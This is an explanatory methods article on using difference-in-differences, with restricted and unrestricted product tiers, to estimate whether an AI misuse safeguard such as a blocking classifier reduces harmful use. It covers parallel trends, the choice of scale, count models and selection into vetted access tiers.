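# Difference-in-Differences with an Unrestricted Comparison Tier for Measuring Whether an AI Safeguard Reduces Misuse

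## What does comparing a restricted tier with an unrestricted one measure?

Difference-in-differences (DiD) estimates the effect of an intervention that was not randomly assigned. The analyst takes the change in an outcome in the group that received the intervention and subtracts the change over the same dates in a group that did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s, and cites a count in which almost a quarter of the empirical working papers of the US National Bureau of Economic Research mention it. Its worked example is Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014 and others did not. AI companies create a similar situation when they apply a safeguard to one version of a product but not another.

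### Tiers, safeguards and misuse

A product tier is one of several versions of an AI service that a company offers on different terms, such as a free chat application, a paid subscription, a business contract, or an application programming interface (API), which lets developers connect their own software to the model. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce misuse, which is harmful use such as getting help with a cyberattack. Safeguards include usage restrictions, identity checks and blocking classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for harmful requests and stop the main model from answering them. The restricted tier has the safeguard and the unrestricted tier does not. The misuse rate is the number of harmful uses per million conversations.

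Two tiers can share one underlying model, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did when the AI company Anthropic launched them in June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered verified security professionals three levels of access, with safeguards adjusted to each level, and excluded people on the Free plan.

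Companies do not always announce such differences. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, submitted 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their APIs. An AI judge rated 18% of each product's website responses as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API responses and 9% of Gemini's. The judge agreed only slightly with human annotators about which response in a pair was more moderated. A separately trained classifier also found more moderation on the websites, but at far higher rates (82% for the websites, 58% for the APIs), so the evidence for the direction of the difference is stronger than the evidence for its size. Anyone planning to compare tiers therefore has to check that the "unrestricted" tier really lacks the safeguard.

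### Three ways to compare the same four numbers

Take an invented example. A company offers one model in two tiers, and each tier has 2 million conversations per period. Between the pre-period and the post-period the company switches on a blocking classifier in the restricted tier. It changes nothing in the unrestricted tier. The misuse rates, in harmful uses per million conversations, are these:

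| | Pre-period | Post-period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tier | 60 | 36 | −24 |
| Unrestricted tier | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Gap (restricted minus unrestricted) | 40 | 20 | −20 |

In raw counts, harmful uses fell from 120 to 72 in the restricted tier and from 40 to 32 in the unrestricted tier.

A manager who looks only at the restricted tier sees the rate fall by 24 per million. This before-after comparison attributes the whole fall to the safeguard, which is correct only if the rate would otherwise have stayed at 60. Other changes may have lowered it too. A popular trick for fooling the model may have stopped working, copycats drawn by a news story may have lost interest, or the company may have retrained the model to refuse more requests in every tier. Something of this kind was happening, because the rate in the unrestricted tier also fell, by 4 per million, with no new safeguard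 there.

A colleague compares the two tiers only after the change and finds 36 harmful uses per million in the restricted tier against 16 in the unrestricted one. This makes the safeguard appear to add 20 harmful uses per million, which has the wrong sign. The two tiers had different users all along, and the restricted tier had 40 more harmful uses per million before the company switched on the classifier, which may well be why it chose that tier. Statisticians call it confounding when something other than the intervention makes the groups differ. Baker and colleagues explain that the after-only comparison would be valid if the choice of group were as good as random. Hardly any company chooses where to place its safeguards that way.

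DiD uses all four numbers. The restricted tier changed by −24 and the unrestricted tier by −4, so the estimate is −24 − (−4) = −20. It is normal in DiD studies for the groups to start far apart. In John Snow's 1850s study of water sources and cholera, the two groups had death rates of 14 and 8 per 1,000 before the water supply changed for one of them (Renson and Westreich, 2025, *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*).

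### Potential outcomes and the proof

Whether −20 is the effect of the safeguard depends on what the restricted tier's misuse rate would have been in the post-period without the safeguard. This rate, called the counterfactual, is one of the tier's two potential outcomes. The other is its misuse rate with the safeguard on, which is the only one the company can observe.

Write R for the misuse rate in the restricted tier and U for the rate in the unrestricted tier, with 0 for the pre-period and 1 for the post-period. A bracket marks a potential outcome, so R₁(off) is the counterfactual. Then:

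Effect on the restricted tier = R₁(on) − R₁(off)

DiD = (R₁ − R₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

The literature calls the effect on the restricted tier the "average treatment effect on the treated", or ATT. The DiD formula contains only observed rates, whereas the effect contains one unobserved rate, and the assumption of parallel trends connects them. It holds that, without the safeguard, average misuse would have changed equally in both tiers:

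R₁(off) − R₀(off) = U₁(off) − U₀(off)

The proof takes a few lines, and Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give a version of it. Start by replacing each observed rate with the potential outcome it represents. R₁ is R₁(on), because the safeguard was running. R₀ is R₀(off), as long as users did not react to the safeguard before it began. U₀ and U₁ are U₀(off) and U₁(off), as long as the safeguard did nothing to the unrestricted tier. So

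DiD = [R₁(on) − R₀(off)] − [U₁(off) − U₀(off)]

Now subtract the counterfactual R₁(off) and add it back:

DiD = [R₁(on) − R₁(off)] + {[R₁(off) − R₀(off)] − [U₁(off) − U₀(off)]}

The term before the plus sign is the safeguard's effect on the restricted tier. The term in curly brackets is the difference between the trends the two tiers would have had without the safeguard. If those trends are parallel, this term is zero and DiD equals the effect.

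In the example, the method estimates the counterfactual by adding the unrestricted tier's change of −4 to the restricted tier's initial rate of 60, which gives 56 harmful uses per million conversations. The observed rate was 36, so the estimated effect is 36 − 56 = −20 per million. Over 2 million conversations, that means 72 harmful uses instead of 112.

The term in curly brackets also gives the size of the error when the assumption fails. Suppose that misuse in the restricted tier would have fallen by 10, to 50, without any safeguard. The true effect is then 36 − 50 = −14 and the term in curly brackets is −10 − (−4) = −6, but DiD is still −20. The error can't be detected from the four observed rates.

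The same four numbers can be rearranged as (R₁ − U₁) − (R₀ − U₀), the gap between the tiers after the intervention minus the gap before it, or 20 − 40. This form makes the parallel trends assumption easier to argue about, and Renson and Westreich use it to show how DiD handles confounding. The after-only comparison is wrong by the amount the tiers would have differed in the post-period without the intervention. Nobody can measure that amount, so DiD substitutes the measured gap from the pre-period. Parallel trends is the claim that these two gaps are equal, here 40 and 40. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (Renson, Dukes and Shahn, 2025) expresses the assumption as a requirement that confounding be as large before the intervention as after it.

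The comparison can still work if the restricted tier attracts worse users, provided that it would have gone on attracting them to the same extent. Roth and colleagues describe a simple model in which this condition holds. Each unit has its own fixed level, all units share the same movement over time, and the remaining variation is unrelated on average to which units receive the intervention. Subtracting the pre-period rate removes the fixed levels, and subtracting the other tier's change removes the shared movement, but neither removes a shock that hits only one tier. The method also assumes that, without the safeguard, both tiers' rates would have changed by the same number of harmful uses per million. Tiers that start at 60 and 20 would need a different counterfactual if their rates moved by the same percentage.

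The formula requires a rate for each tier from before the safeguard. Fable 5 has no pre-period of its own because its classifiers were in place from launch day, so its launch cannot be used for a DiD estimate. A later change to a safeguard can be used, but the result estimates the effect of that change.

### The same estimate as a regression

Analysts usually obtain DiD from a regression, a procedure that fits an equation to data. Let each row of data be one conversation and let Y be the number of harmful uses in it, multiplied by a million so that averages come out as misuse rates. "Restricted" equals 1 for conversations in the restricted tier and 0 otherwise; "After" equals 1 in the post-period and 0 otherwise. The equation is

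Y = a + b × Restricted + c × After + d × (Restricted × After) + error

With the invented numbers, a is 20, the starting rate in the unrestricted tier. The tier term b is 40, the starting gap between the tiers. The period term c is −4, the change in the unrestricted tier. The interaction term d is −20, the DiD estimate, and applies only to restricted-tier conversations in the post-period. The four terms add up to 36, the rate in the table for the restricted tier in the post-period.

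Baker and colleagues run both calculations on the Medicaid data and get identical answers. They also show that the estimate depends heavily on how counties are weighted. When every county counts equally, the estimated effect of the expansion in 2014 is 0.1 more deaths per 100,000 adults. When counties are weighted by adult population, it is 2.6 fewer. The first figure estimates the effect in the average county, and the second estimates the effect on the average adult. Neither estimate is precise, and the exercise is a teaching example, but the same choice arises with AI products. A rate per million conversations gives the most weight to the heaviest users. Calculating each user's misuse rate and then averaging those rates gives every user equal weight, so the effect of a safeguard that stops a handful of prolific abusers will look much smaller on that measure.

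Some analysts replace the tier term with a separate constant for every user. Roth and colleagues note that this leaves the estimate unchanged when the data follow the same units through both periods, and that the version with tier, period and interaction terms also works when the data cover different units in each period. Product logs mostly contain different users in each period, since users come and go. The regression also gives a standard error, but a formula that treats 8 million conversations as independent ignores anything that affected a whole tier at once.

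### The conditions

For DiD to equal the effect on the restricted tier, five things have to be true.

- Parallel trends: without the safeguard, average misuse would have changed equally in both tiers.
- No anticipation: users did not change their behaviour before the safeguard started because they expected it.
- No spillover: the safeguard did not affect misuse in the unrestricted tier.
- Stable membership: each tier had the same mix of users in the pre-period and the post-period.
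- Equal measurement: the company detected and counted misuse in the same way in both tiers and both periods.

Anticipation can be partly corrected for. If an announcement changes behaviour, Baker and colleagues would date the intervention from the announcement. For a safeguard, the pre-period would then end the day before users heard of it.

Textbooks often leave unstated the assumption that each group's membership stays stable. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, show why this matters using research on Napster, the early music-sharing service, based on household surveys from 1996 to 2002. The earliest internet users in the surveys tended to be younger, richer and more technically skilled. Later arrivals were more varied and included more households unwilling to pay much for recorded music. Average spending on music among internet users would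 have dropped for that reason alone, and an analyst who ignored the change would have blamed too much of the drop on Napster. Similarly, if a restricted tier gains many harmless new users, its misuse rate falls even if the original abusers carry on as before. Sant'Anna and Xu offer an estimator that allows for such changes and a test of whether they matter. Both need data on users' characteristics, and the estimator loses some precision if the mix of users was stable.

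Researchers disagree about how much to trust the design before checking these conditions. Baker and colleagues call DiD "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design", and "quasi-experimental" suggests something close to an experiment. Renson and Westreich want epidemiologists to stop using that term for DiD. They think a study deserves it when its assumptions are uncontroversial, as when a lottery decides who receives an intervention. The parallel trends assumption isn't about how people came to receive the intervention. If assignment was random, DiD is unnecessary, because comparing the groups' outcomes afterward would be enough.

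The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Baker and colleagues also say that parallel trends need not hold when people with a stake in the outcome choose who gets the intervention. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) describes the assumption as a joint restriction on how units come to receive the intervention and how their outcomes change over time. The stricter view seems right for safeguards. A company chooses which tier to restrict and when, often for reasons related to misuse, so the figure of −20 is only as credible as the argument that misuse in the two tiers would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard.

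### What the estimate leaves out

Even if all five conditions hold, −20 is the average effect on the restricted tier and does not predict the effect on the unrestricted tier. The unrestricted tier had only 16 harmful uses per million in the post-period, so the classifier could not remove 20 there. The two tiers' users may also differ in what they ask for and in how hard they try to get around a refusal.

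The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on total harm. In the example, the restricted tier had 40 fewer harmful uses than it would have had without the safeguard. If some of the people who would have made those requests took them to another company's model, total harmful uses fell by fewer than 40. The misuse rate also counts a clumsy phishing email and a working attack on a hospital network as one harmful use each, so a classifier that stops amateurs but misses experts can lower the rate a lot while preventing little of the damage.

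A DiD estimate based on misuse does not count the harmless requests a safeguard blocks, and there can be many. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. People with biology questions were affected far more, because the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted. If the old and new classifiers stopped the same harmful requests, the estimate would be the same for both. In the invented example, a classifier that refused every request would bring the restricted tier's misuse rate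 to 0 and the estimate to −56, the best possible score, even though legitimate users would get no answers.

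## On what scale must misuse in the two tiers move in parallel?

The estimate of −20 depends on the assumption that, without the safeguard, the two tiers' misuse rates would have changed by the same absolute amount. The four observed rates are equally compatible with the assumption that they would have changed by the same percentage, which gives a different estimate.

### Equal amounts or equal percentages

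The unrestricted tier's rate fell from 20 to 16, a drop of 4 per million or 20%. Taking 4 off the restricted tier's 60 gave the counterfactual of 56. Taking off 20% gives 48. Renson and Westreich write out the percentage version, which in the notation used earlier is

R₁(off) = R₀ × U₁ / U₀ = 60 × 16 / 20 = 48

| | Equal absolute changes | Equal percentage changes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual rate | 56 | 48 |
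| Observed rate | 36 | 36 |
| Effect per million conversations | −20 | −12 |
| Effect as a share of the counterfactual | −36% | −25% |
| Harmful uses prevented in 2 million conversations | 40 | 24 |

A company can report the effect as a percentage in either case. The disagreement is about what would have happened without the safeguard.

Misuse in the two tiers would change by both the same amount and the same percentage only if the tiers started at the same rate or if misuse would not have changed at all. For example, a drop of 4 is 20% of a starting rate of 20 but less than 7% of a starting rate of 60. Economists usually express the percentage assumption in logarithms, because two numbers that change by the same percentage have logarithms that change by the same amount. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, warn that trends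 that are parallel in logarithms diverge in the original units, and vice versa.

In the regression terms from the invented example (a = 20, b = 40, c = −4, d = −20), the effect under equal percentage changes is

d − (b × c / a) = −20 − (−8) = −12

The correction is large when the tiers start far apart or when misuse in the unrestricted tier moves a lot.

The choice of scale can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose the restricted tier's misuse rate rises from 60 to 75 and the unrestricted tier's rises from 20 to 30. The increases are 15 and 10, so the DiD estimate is +5 and the safeguard seems to have increased misuse. But the unrestricted tier's rate grew by 50%. If the restricted tier's rate had grown by the same proportion, it would have reached 90. The actual rate of 75 is about 17% lower, which suggests that the safeguard reduced misuse.

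McConnell (2024), in *Can't See the Forest for the Logs*, gives a condition for such reversals. In the terms above, the signs differ when d lies between 0 and b × c / a, which is 20 here. (McConnell compares only the absolute sizes, but the two quantities must also have the same sign.) McConnell also re-estimated three recent studies from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that had used logarithms. In the two whose groups started far apart, some key estimates lost statistical significance and others changed sign. In the third, which had matched workers partly on their earlier outcomes, the two scales largely agreed.

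### When the scale does not matter

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show when the choice of scale does not matter. They consider every strictly monotone transformation of the outcome, meaning any transformation that preserves the order of the values, such as a logarithm or a square root. Here the outcome is each user's number of harmful uses in a period, and F(y) is the share of a tier's users with at most y harmful uses. Parallel trends holds under every such transformation if and only if, with the safeguard off, F(y) would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both tiers for every y. This condition is stricter than requiring equal changes in the average number of harmful uses.

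They show that this can happen in three ways. Chance may in effect have decided who used which tier, so that the distribution of misuse is the same in both tiers in each period. The distribution in each tier may stay constant over time. Or a certain share of users may have a distribution that changes over time but is the same in both tiers, while the rest have distributions that differ between the tiers but stay constant.

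Tiers with starting averages of 60 and 20 cannot have identical distributions. If the unrestricted tier's fall from 20 to 16 is more than noise, its distribution is not constant over time either. The remaining possibility is a blend of the two conditions. Suppose that casual users account for half the conversations in each tier and that their misuse rate would fall from 20 to 12 in both. Settled users account for the other half, and their rate stays at 100 in the restricted tier and 20 in the unrestricted one. The tier averages would then fall by the same amount, from 60 to 56 and from 20 to 16. But this requires that whatever reduced misuse among casual users had no effect on settled users, including those responsible for most of the misuse. A retrained model would be unlikely to affect only casual users. Abadie and colleagues make the same objection about household income, where business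 cycles affect everyone and states differ persistently.

An analyst can sometimes use data to reject the condition, by adding the unrestricted tier's change in distribution to the restricted tier's starting distribution and checking for negative shares, which are impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to US minimum-wage increases. With 2007 as the starting year, the implied share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour was negative, so they rejected the condition. With 2010 as the starting year, they could not reject it, but that does not prove it held.

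Even where the condition holds, it does not settle the choice between 56 and 48. In the blend just described, the average falls by 7% in the restricted tier and by 20% in the unrestricted tier. The theorem is about transforming each user's count and then averaging, whereas the percentage comparison averages first and then takes a ratio. For this reason, *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026), a study of how parenthood affects earnings, treats parallel trends in logarithms, in ratios and in logarithms of averages as separate assumptions. The distinction matters most when the analyst marks each conversation as harmful or harmless. If parallel trends holds for one numerical coding of those two outcomes, it holds for any other, as Roth and Sant'Anna point out, but the analyst must still choose between absolute and percentage changes in the tier's rate.

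Similar starting rates are a more practical protection against results that depend on the choice of scale. Abadie and colleagues found that their estimates of the minimum wage's effect on household income were robust to this choice, and attributed this to control variables that had made the states' starting levels similar. Product tiers whose starting misuse rates differ threefold lack this protection.

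### Users with no incidents

Most users have a count of zero, which has no logarithm, so an analyst who prefers percentages can't simply run the ordinary regression on the logarithm of each user's count. A common workaround is to add 1 to every count first. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the estimate then depends on the unit of measurement. If the intervention changes the share of users at zero, choosing a suitable unit can produce an estimate of any size.

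Suppose two users each hold 100 conversations per period. The first goes from 1 harmful use to none, and the second goes from 20 to 10. If the outcome is the number of harmful uses, the logarithm of 1 plus the outcome falls by 0.69 for the first user and 0.65 for the second. If the outcome is harmful uses per million conversations, the first user goes from 10,000 to 0 and the second from 200,000 to 100,000, so the falls are 9.21 and 0.69. Changing the unit makes stopping count for about thirteen times as much as halving, even though the users' behaviour is the same. Chen and Roth found this sensitivity in a published DiD study of tariff cuts and bribes to customs officers in Mozambique, where the estimate was −3.7 with bribes in local currency and −0.11 with bribes in thousands of US dollars.

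Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, avoids the difficulty. It models the logarithm of the average, and an average is positive even when most users are at zero. The equation is

average of Y = exp(a + b × Restricted + c × After + d × (Restricted × After))

where exp is the exponential function, which undoes the logarithm, and the four letters take new values. With the invented rates,

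exp(d) = (36 / 60) / (16 / 20) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

which is the 25% reduction in the table. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review this "ratio in ratios" and recommend Poisson estimation for counts.

In the Mozambican case, the average bribe fell by 75% for products whose tariffs had not changed. The same percentage fall would have taken the average for the affected products from 10,527 to 2,602 in local currency. The actual average was 465, so Chen and Roth put the effect at −82%. Assuming equal absolute changes instead gives a counterfactual of 6,957 and an effect of −93%.

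Despite the name, the counts need not follow a Poisson distribution. The estimate is sound if the equation for the average is right. The standard errors, however, must allow for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution would, as they will if a few prolific abusers cause most of the incidents. *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections* (Wooldridge, 2026) extends the method to data with different people in each period, such as most product logs, provided the population itself is stable.

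An analyst who chooses Poisson regression only to handle zeros also has to assume equal percentage changes. Ordinary regression on the untransformed counts handles zeros equally well and assumes equal absolute changes. For yes/no outcomes, Wooldridge suggests starting with a linear model and running a nonlinear one as a check. In an example about immigration enforcement and enrolment in US food assistance, the linear model estimated a fall of 1.9 percentage points and the nonlinear model 1.7. When the models allowed each group its own trend, the estimates were 3.7 and 4.6 points.

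### Misuse per what?

A rate can change because its denominator changes. Suppose harmful uses in the restricted tier fall from 120 to 96 while conversations fall from 2 million to 1.5 million. The misuse rate rises from 60 to 64 per million, even though there is less misuse. This could happen if the classifier refused so many harmless requests that ordinary users left. *Ratio metrics* (2014), a blog post about product experiments at Spotify, criticises average session length on similar grounds, because a few extra short sessions lower the average even if all the existing listening continues.

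If the unrestricted tier's rate falls from 20 to 16 per million on a steady 2 million conversations, as before, DiD on the rates is (64 − 60) − (16 − 20) = +8, and the safeguard looks harmful. One remedy Chen and Roth describe is to divide by a quantity that predates the intervention. Dividing the safeguarded tier's 96 harmful uses by its pre-period 2 million conversations gives 48 per million, and DiD becomes (48 − 60) − (16 − 20) = −8.

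Which figure is better depends on why half a million conversations disappeared. If the safeguard drove away harmless users, the smaller denominator is one of its effects, and −8 is the better guide to harm. But the restricted tier may have many students, and a quarter of its conversations, harmful ones included, may have stopped for the summer. In that case, it would have had 90 harmful uses if the remaining users behaved as before, so the actual 96 is an increase.

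The denominator also determines what the estimate measures. Harmful uses per conversation measure how often the product is used for harm, while the total number of harmful uses is closer to what matters to victims. Dividing by active users helps when blocked users keep trying, because someone who is refused may open five new conversations. This lowers the rate per conversation without making anyone safer, but doesn't change the number of active users.

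### Matching the scale to the cause

Choosing a scale means assuming something about why misuse changed in the unrestricted tier. If the company retrained the shared model to refuse a fifth of the harmful requests it used to answer, both tiers would lose a fifth of their misuse, and the counterfactual would be 48. If instead a news story had drawn copycats to both tiers at the same rate per million conversations, and they then lost interest, both tiers would lose 4 per million, and the counterfactual would be 56. If both causes contributed to the drop, the counterfactual would lie between 48 and 56.

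The assumption that misuse changes by the same percentage in both tiers usually fits when the model becomes more capable. Existing abusers' requests then succeed more often, so a tier with three times as many of those requests gains three times as many harmful uses. Assuming equal absolute changes fits better if the more capable model makes possible a new kind of misuse that is equally common in both tiers.

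User growth mainly affects raw counts. If both tiers double in size and keep the same mix of users, harmful uses double in each while the misuse rates stay the same. When the tiers differ in size, counts should therefore be compared by percentage change. McConnell quotes the economist Amy Finkelstein making this argument about hospitals, which vary too much in size for equal absolute growth to be plausible.

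Abadie and colleagues think analysts rarely have clear grounds for preferring one scale. An AI company is better placed than most to choose, because it knows when it retrained a model and can sort incidents by type. When misuse rates are as far apart as 60 and 20, percentages seem the more natural starting point, since most of these causes act on existing misuse. That makes −12 at least as credible as −20. Neither scale corrects for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high rate to be followed by one nearer the average. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that regression to the mean can still bias nonlinear DiD when the groups' outcomes were distributed differently beforehand.

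The company should choose the scale before anyone sees the data. McConnell objects to the common practice of adopting whichever scale makes the groups' pre-intervention trends look parallel. Several scales can pass that test, and Roth and Sant'Anna note that parallel trends before the intervention do not guarantee parallel trends after it on any scale. An analyst who has seen both results can also choose to report a 17% cut rather than a rise of 5 per million and justify the choice afterwards. A plan written in advance should name the denominator, the scale and the cause of change that justifies that scale, and commit the company to publishing the estimate on the other scale too.

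## How does selection into tiers break parallel trends?

Users choose an AI product tier for its price or features, providers admit some users only after vetting them, and providers decide which tier to restrict. The resulting differences in misuse between tiers don't bias DiD if they would have stayed the same size without the safeguard. Parallel trends fails when the reasons for these choices also predict how misuse will change.

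### Choosing, vetting and restricting

Users sort themselves into tiers by price and features, even if the provider does not care which tier they choose. A free chat application attracts people who won't pay and people who would rather not give a card number. An API attracts developers, including the few who want to automate thousands of harmful requests.

Vetting is deliberate, and providers now use it for the models that are best at hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are converging on "selective access", where they help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. Anthropic's own scheme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with a small group of organisations that secure critical software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

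Besides requests about cybersecurity and biology, the classifiers on the general public's Fable 5 blocked attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking at launch, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain. Security professionals can get looser settings through the Cyber Verification Program. As of December 2026, Anthropic's terms cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but do not list Fable. The three levels of access are:

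| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

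Every applicant goes through identity or business verification and describes their security work. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. An earlier version of the terms, from October, said Anthropic might turn an organisation away, for example, if its main business was not defensive work, if a government could compel access to the model, or if its customers were mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies.

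The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and other customers use some of the same models with the ordinary safeguards. An analyst could therefore treat ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 as the restricted tier and Defense Access users of the same model as the comparison tier, although approved users still have some requests blocked.

Finally, the provider chooses which tier to restrict. It may pick the tier with the most misuse, the one where it expects the classifier to work best, or the one where blocks will annoy the fewest paying customers. It may also react to a surge in misuse, like the one that preceded the restriction of the chatbot Grok in January 2026.

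### Why vetted users may follow a different trend

Suppose Anthropic tightened the classifiers for ordinary Opus 5.5 users and compared their misuse with that of Defense Access users. Suppose also that a new jailbreak spread on a forum in the same month. The jailbreak would probably raise misuse more among ordinary users, who lose little if an anonymous account is banned, than among verified professionals, who have reputations to protect and have usually agreed to let Anthropic retain data for monitoring. DiD would count the extra misuse as an effect of the tighter classifiers and make them look less effective than they were.

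Misuse among vetted users can also change for reasons that don't affect ordinary users. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires a phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived API keys, the credentials software uses to reach the model. If these changes prevent 3 harmful uses per million by people with stolen credentials, an analyst who expects the same reduction among ordinary users will understate the effect of a classifier introduced that month by 3 per million.

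The timing of applications can also break parallel trends. Anthropic's October terms advised security professionals to apply if classifiers were blocking their work, so many would join when they were doing an unusual amount of malware analysis or exploit testing. If the company's detection system misclassifies some of that work as misuse, these users' measured misuse rate will be near its peak when they join and will tend to fall afterwards.

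Vetting also keeps whole groups out of the unrestricted tier. If misuse grows among organisations that Anthropic will not admit, the growth appears only among ordinary users. Parallel trends can still hold, but an analyst has to know what the vetting selects for and whether that is related to changes in misuse.

### What the choice may depend on

Ghanem and colleagues give this requirement an exact form. Let Δ be the change in one user's misuse between the pre-period and the post-period with the safeguard off. Let ω (omega) be all the information that influenced which tier the user ended up in, apart from pure chance. Their general condition is

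average Δ among users with any given ω = average Δ among all users

Parallel trends holds for every way of sorting users on ω if and only if this equation is true. The information behind the choice can predict the level of a user's misuse very well, but it must not predict the change.

The condition is sufficient because if ω does not help to predict Δ, sorting users on ω cannot produce tiers with different average changes. It is also necessary. If it fails, some values of ω go with a below-average change in misuse, and a rule that restricts only users with those values breaks parallel trends by giving the restricted tier a lower trend.

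The company may not have used that rule. Parallel trends can also hold by coincidence. Ghanem and colleagues found such cases in a simulation, for particular combinations of how much decision-makers care about the future and how strongly shocks persist, but set them aside because an analyst would not normally want to rely on them. Their analysis covers whole classes of selection rules because outsiders seldom know the exact one. They think an analyst who does know the rule should use a method that exploits it directly instead of DiD. An AI company that restricts every account above a written threshold knows its exact rule.

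If the analyst assumes nothing about selection, ω could include anything, even events in the post-period, and parallel trends holds for every selection rule only if each user's misuse would have changed by exactly the same amount without the safeguard. Ghanem and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" result. Product data can easily refute this condition. Most users have no harmful uses in either period, so everyone's change would have to be zero, but the average in the unrestricted tier fell from 20 to 16. Any DiD estimate from product tiers therefore depends on some assumption about how users ended up with or without the safeguard.

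The mildest condition applies when selection depends only on fixed traits. For example, hobbyists may choose the free tier to avoid paying, while companies choose a business contract because they need support. Hobbyists may misuse the product far more, but parallel trends requires the average change in misuse to be the same for both groups. That is plausible if misuse changes because the developer retrains the model and every user loses the same number of harmful answers. It is less plausible if people who avoid paying also try tricks from forums, because a new trick would then raise misuse mostly in the free tier.

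Parallel trends requires much more if selection depends on past outcomes, as when the company restricts users or tiers because of their recent misuse. Apart from changes common to everyone, misuse must then be a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its next value is its current value. If a tier is 20 per million above average this month, its expected misuse next month must also be 20 per million above average. Misuse driven by news stories and short-lived tricks will rarely behave like this.

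Parallel trends does not require the martingale condition if the company chooses which tier to restrict using pre-period information unrelated to the level of misuse. For example, it might restrict its consumer application first because the classifier is too slow for API customers. Parallel trends then requires only that a tier's tolerance for delay does not predict the change in its misuse.

Under selection on expected effects, the company restricts the tier where it thinks the safeguard will reduce misuse most. The effect usually depends on how much misuse there would have been without the safeguard. A classifier that stops a third of harmful requests prevents 20 per million if there would have been 60, and 30 if there would have been 90. So a company that could foresee the effect would choose the tier where misuse was about to be high, and parallel trends would fail. If the company instead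 forecasts the effect from recent misuse, parallel trends again requires the martingale condition. If it relies on fixed traits, such as the languages the classifier handles well, the milder condition for fixed traits is enough.

When a company restricts a whole tier at once, the same conditions apply to the tier rather than the user. An outside analyst would have only one decision, about two tiers, from which to judge what the company knew and why it acted.

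Renson and colleagues take a stricter view of selection on past outcomes. They assume that variables connected in a causal diagram are correlated, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. Under that assumption, analysts can reject parallel trends if past outcomes affected who received the intervention, or if the confounding factors before the intervention differ from those after it. The confounding factors would differ, for example, if a student discount explained part of the gap between the tiers and then ended. Renson and colleagues are also suspicious of cases where past outcomes affect later ones. Account bans create such a case, because a user banned for misuse last month may be unable to offend this month.

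### Putting a size on the bias

When the conditions fail, the error in DiD has two parts. For selection on information from the pre-period, and assuming that departures from the average fade at a constant rate, Ghanem and colleagues' formula is

DiD − true effect = difference in surprises + (ρ − 1) × starting gap

A surprise is the part of a tier's post-period misuse that nobody could have predicted from the pre-period. Surprises differ between tiers if the company acted on advance knowledge, for example that a criminal group was about to move to the free tier. ρ (rho) is the share of a departure from the average that persists into the next period. Under the martingale condition ρ is 1, so ρ − 1 measures the deviation from that condition.

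In the running example, the starting gap between the tiers is 40 per million. With a martingale deviation of −0.1, the fading part of the bias is −0.1 × 40 = −4 per million. The gap would have shrunk from 40 to 36 without the safeguard, and DiD counts that drop as part of the safeguard's effect. If the surprises are equal, the true effect is −16, not the DiD estimate of −20. With a deviation of −0.2, the true effect would be −12, the same as under equal percentage changes, because that assumption also implies that the gap shrinks by a fifth.

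If the two tiers had started with the same rate, the fading part would be zero for any value of ρ. A large starting gap causes no bias under parallel trends, but it multiplies the bias from any failure of the martingale condition.

Nobody can observe ρ directly for the restricted tier, because the safeguard changes that tier's later outcomes. Ghanem and colleagues suggest substituting either the persistence of outcomes between two earlier periods or their persistence in the comparison group over the study period. They use the corresponding difference between earlier periods as a benchmark for the difference in surprises.

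They tested this on National Supported Work, a US job-training programme from the 1970s, because a randomised experiment provides a reliable answer. The estimated gain in earnings was $1,794 in the experiment but $3,621 with DiD, which compared the 185 trainees with 15,992 people from outside the experiment. A pre-trend test did not reveal the error. Before the programme, trainees earned $12,119 less than the comparison group, and the two proxies for ρ were 0.60 and 0.70, so a large part of the gap would have closed without any training.

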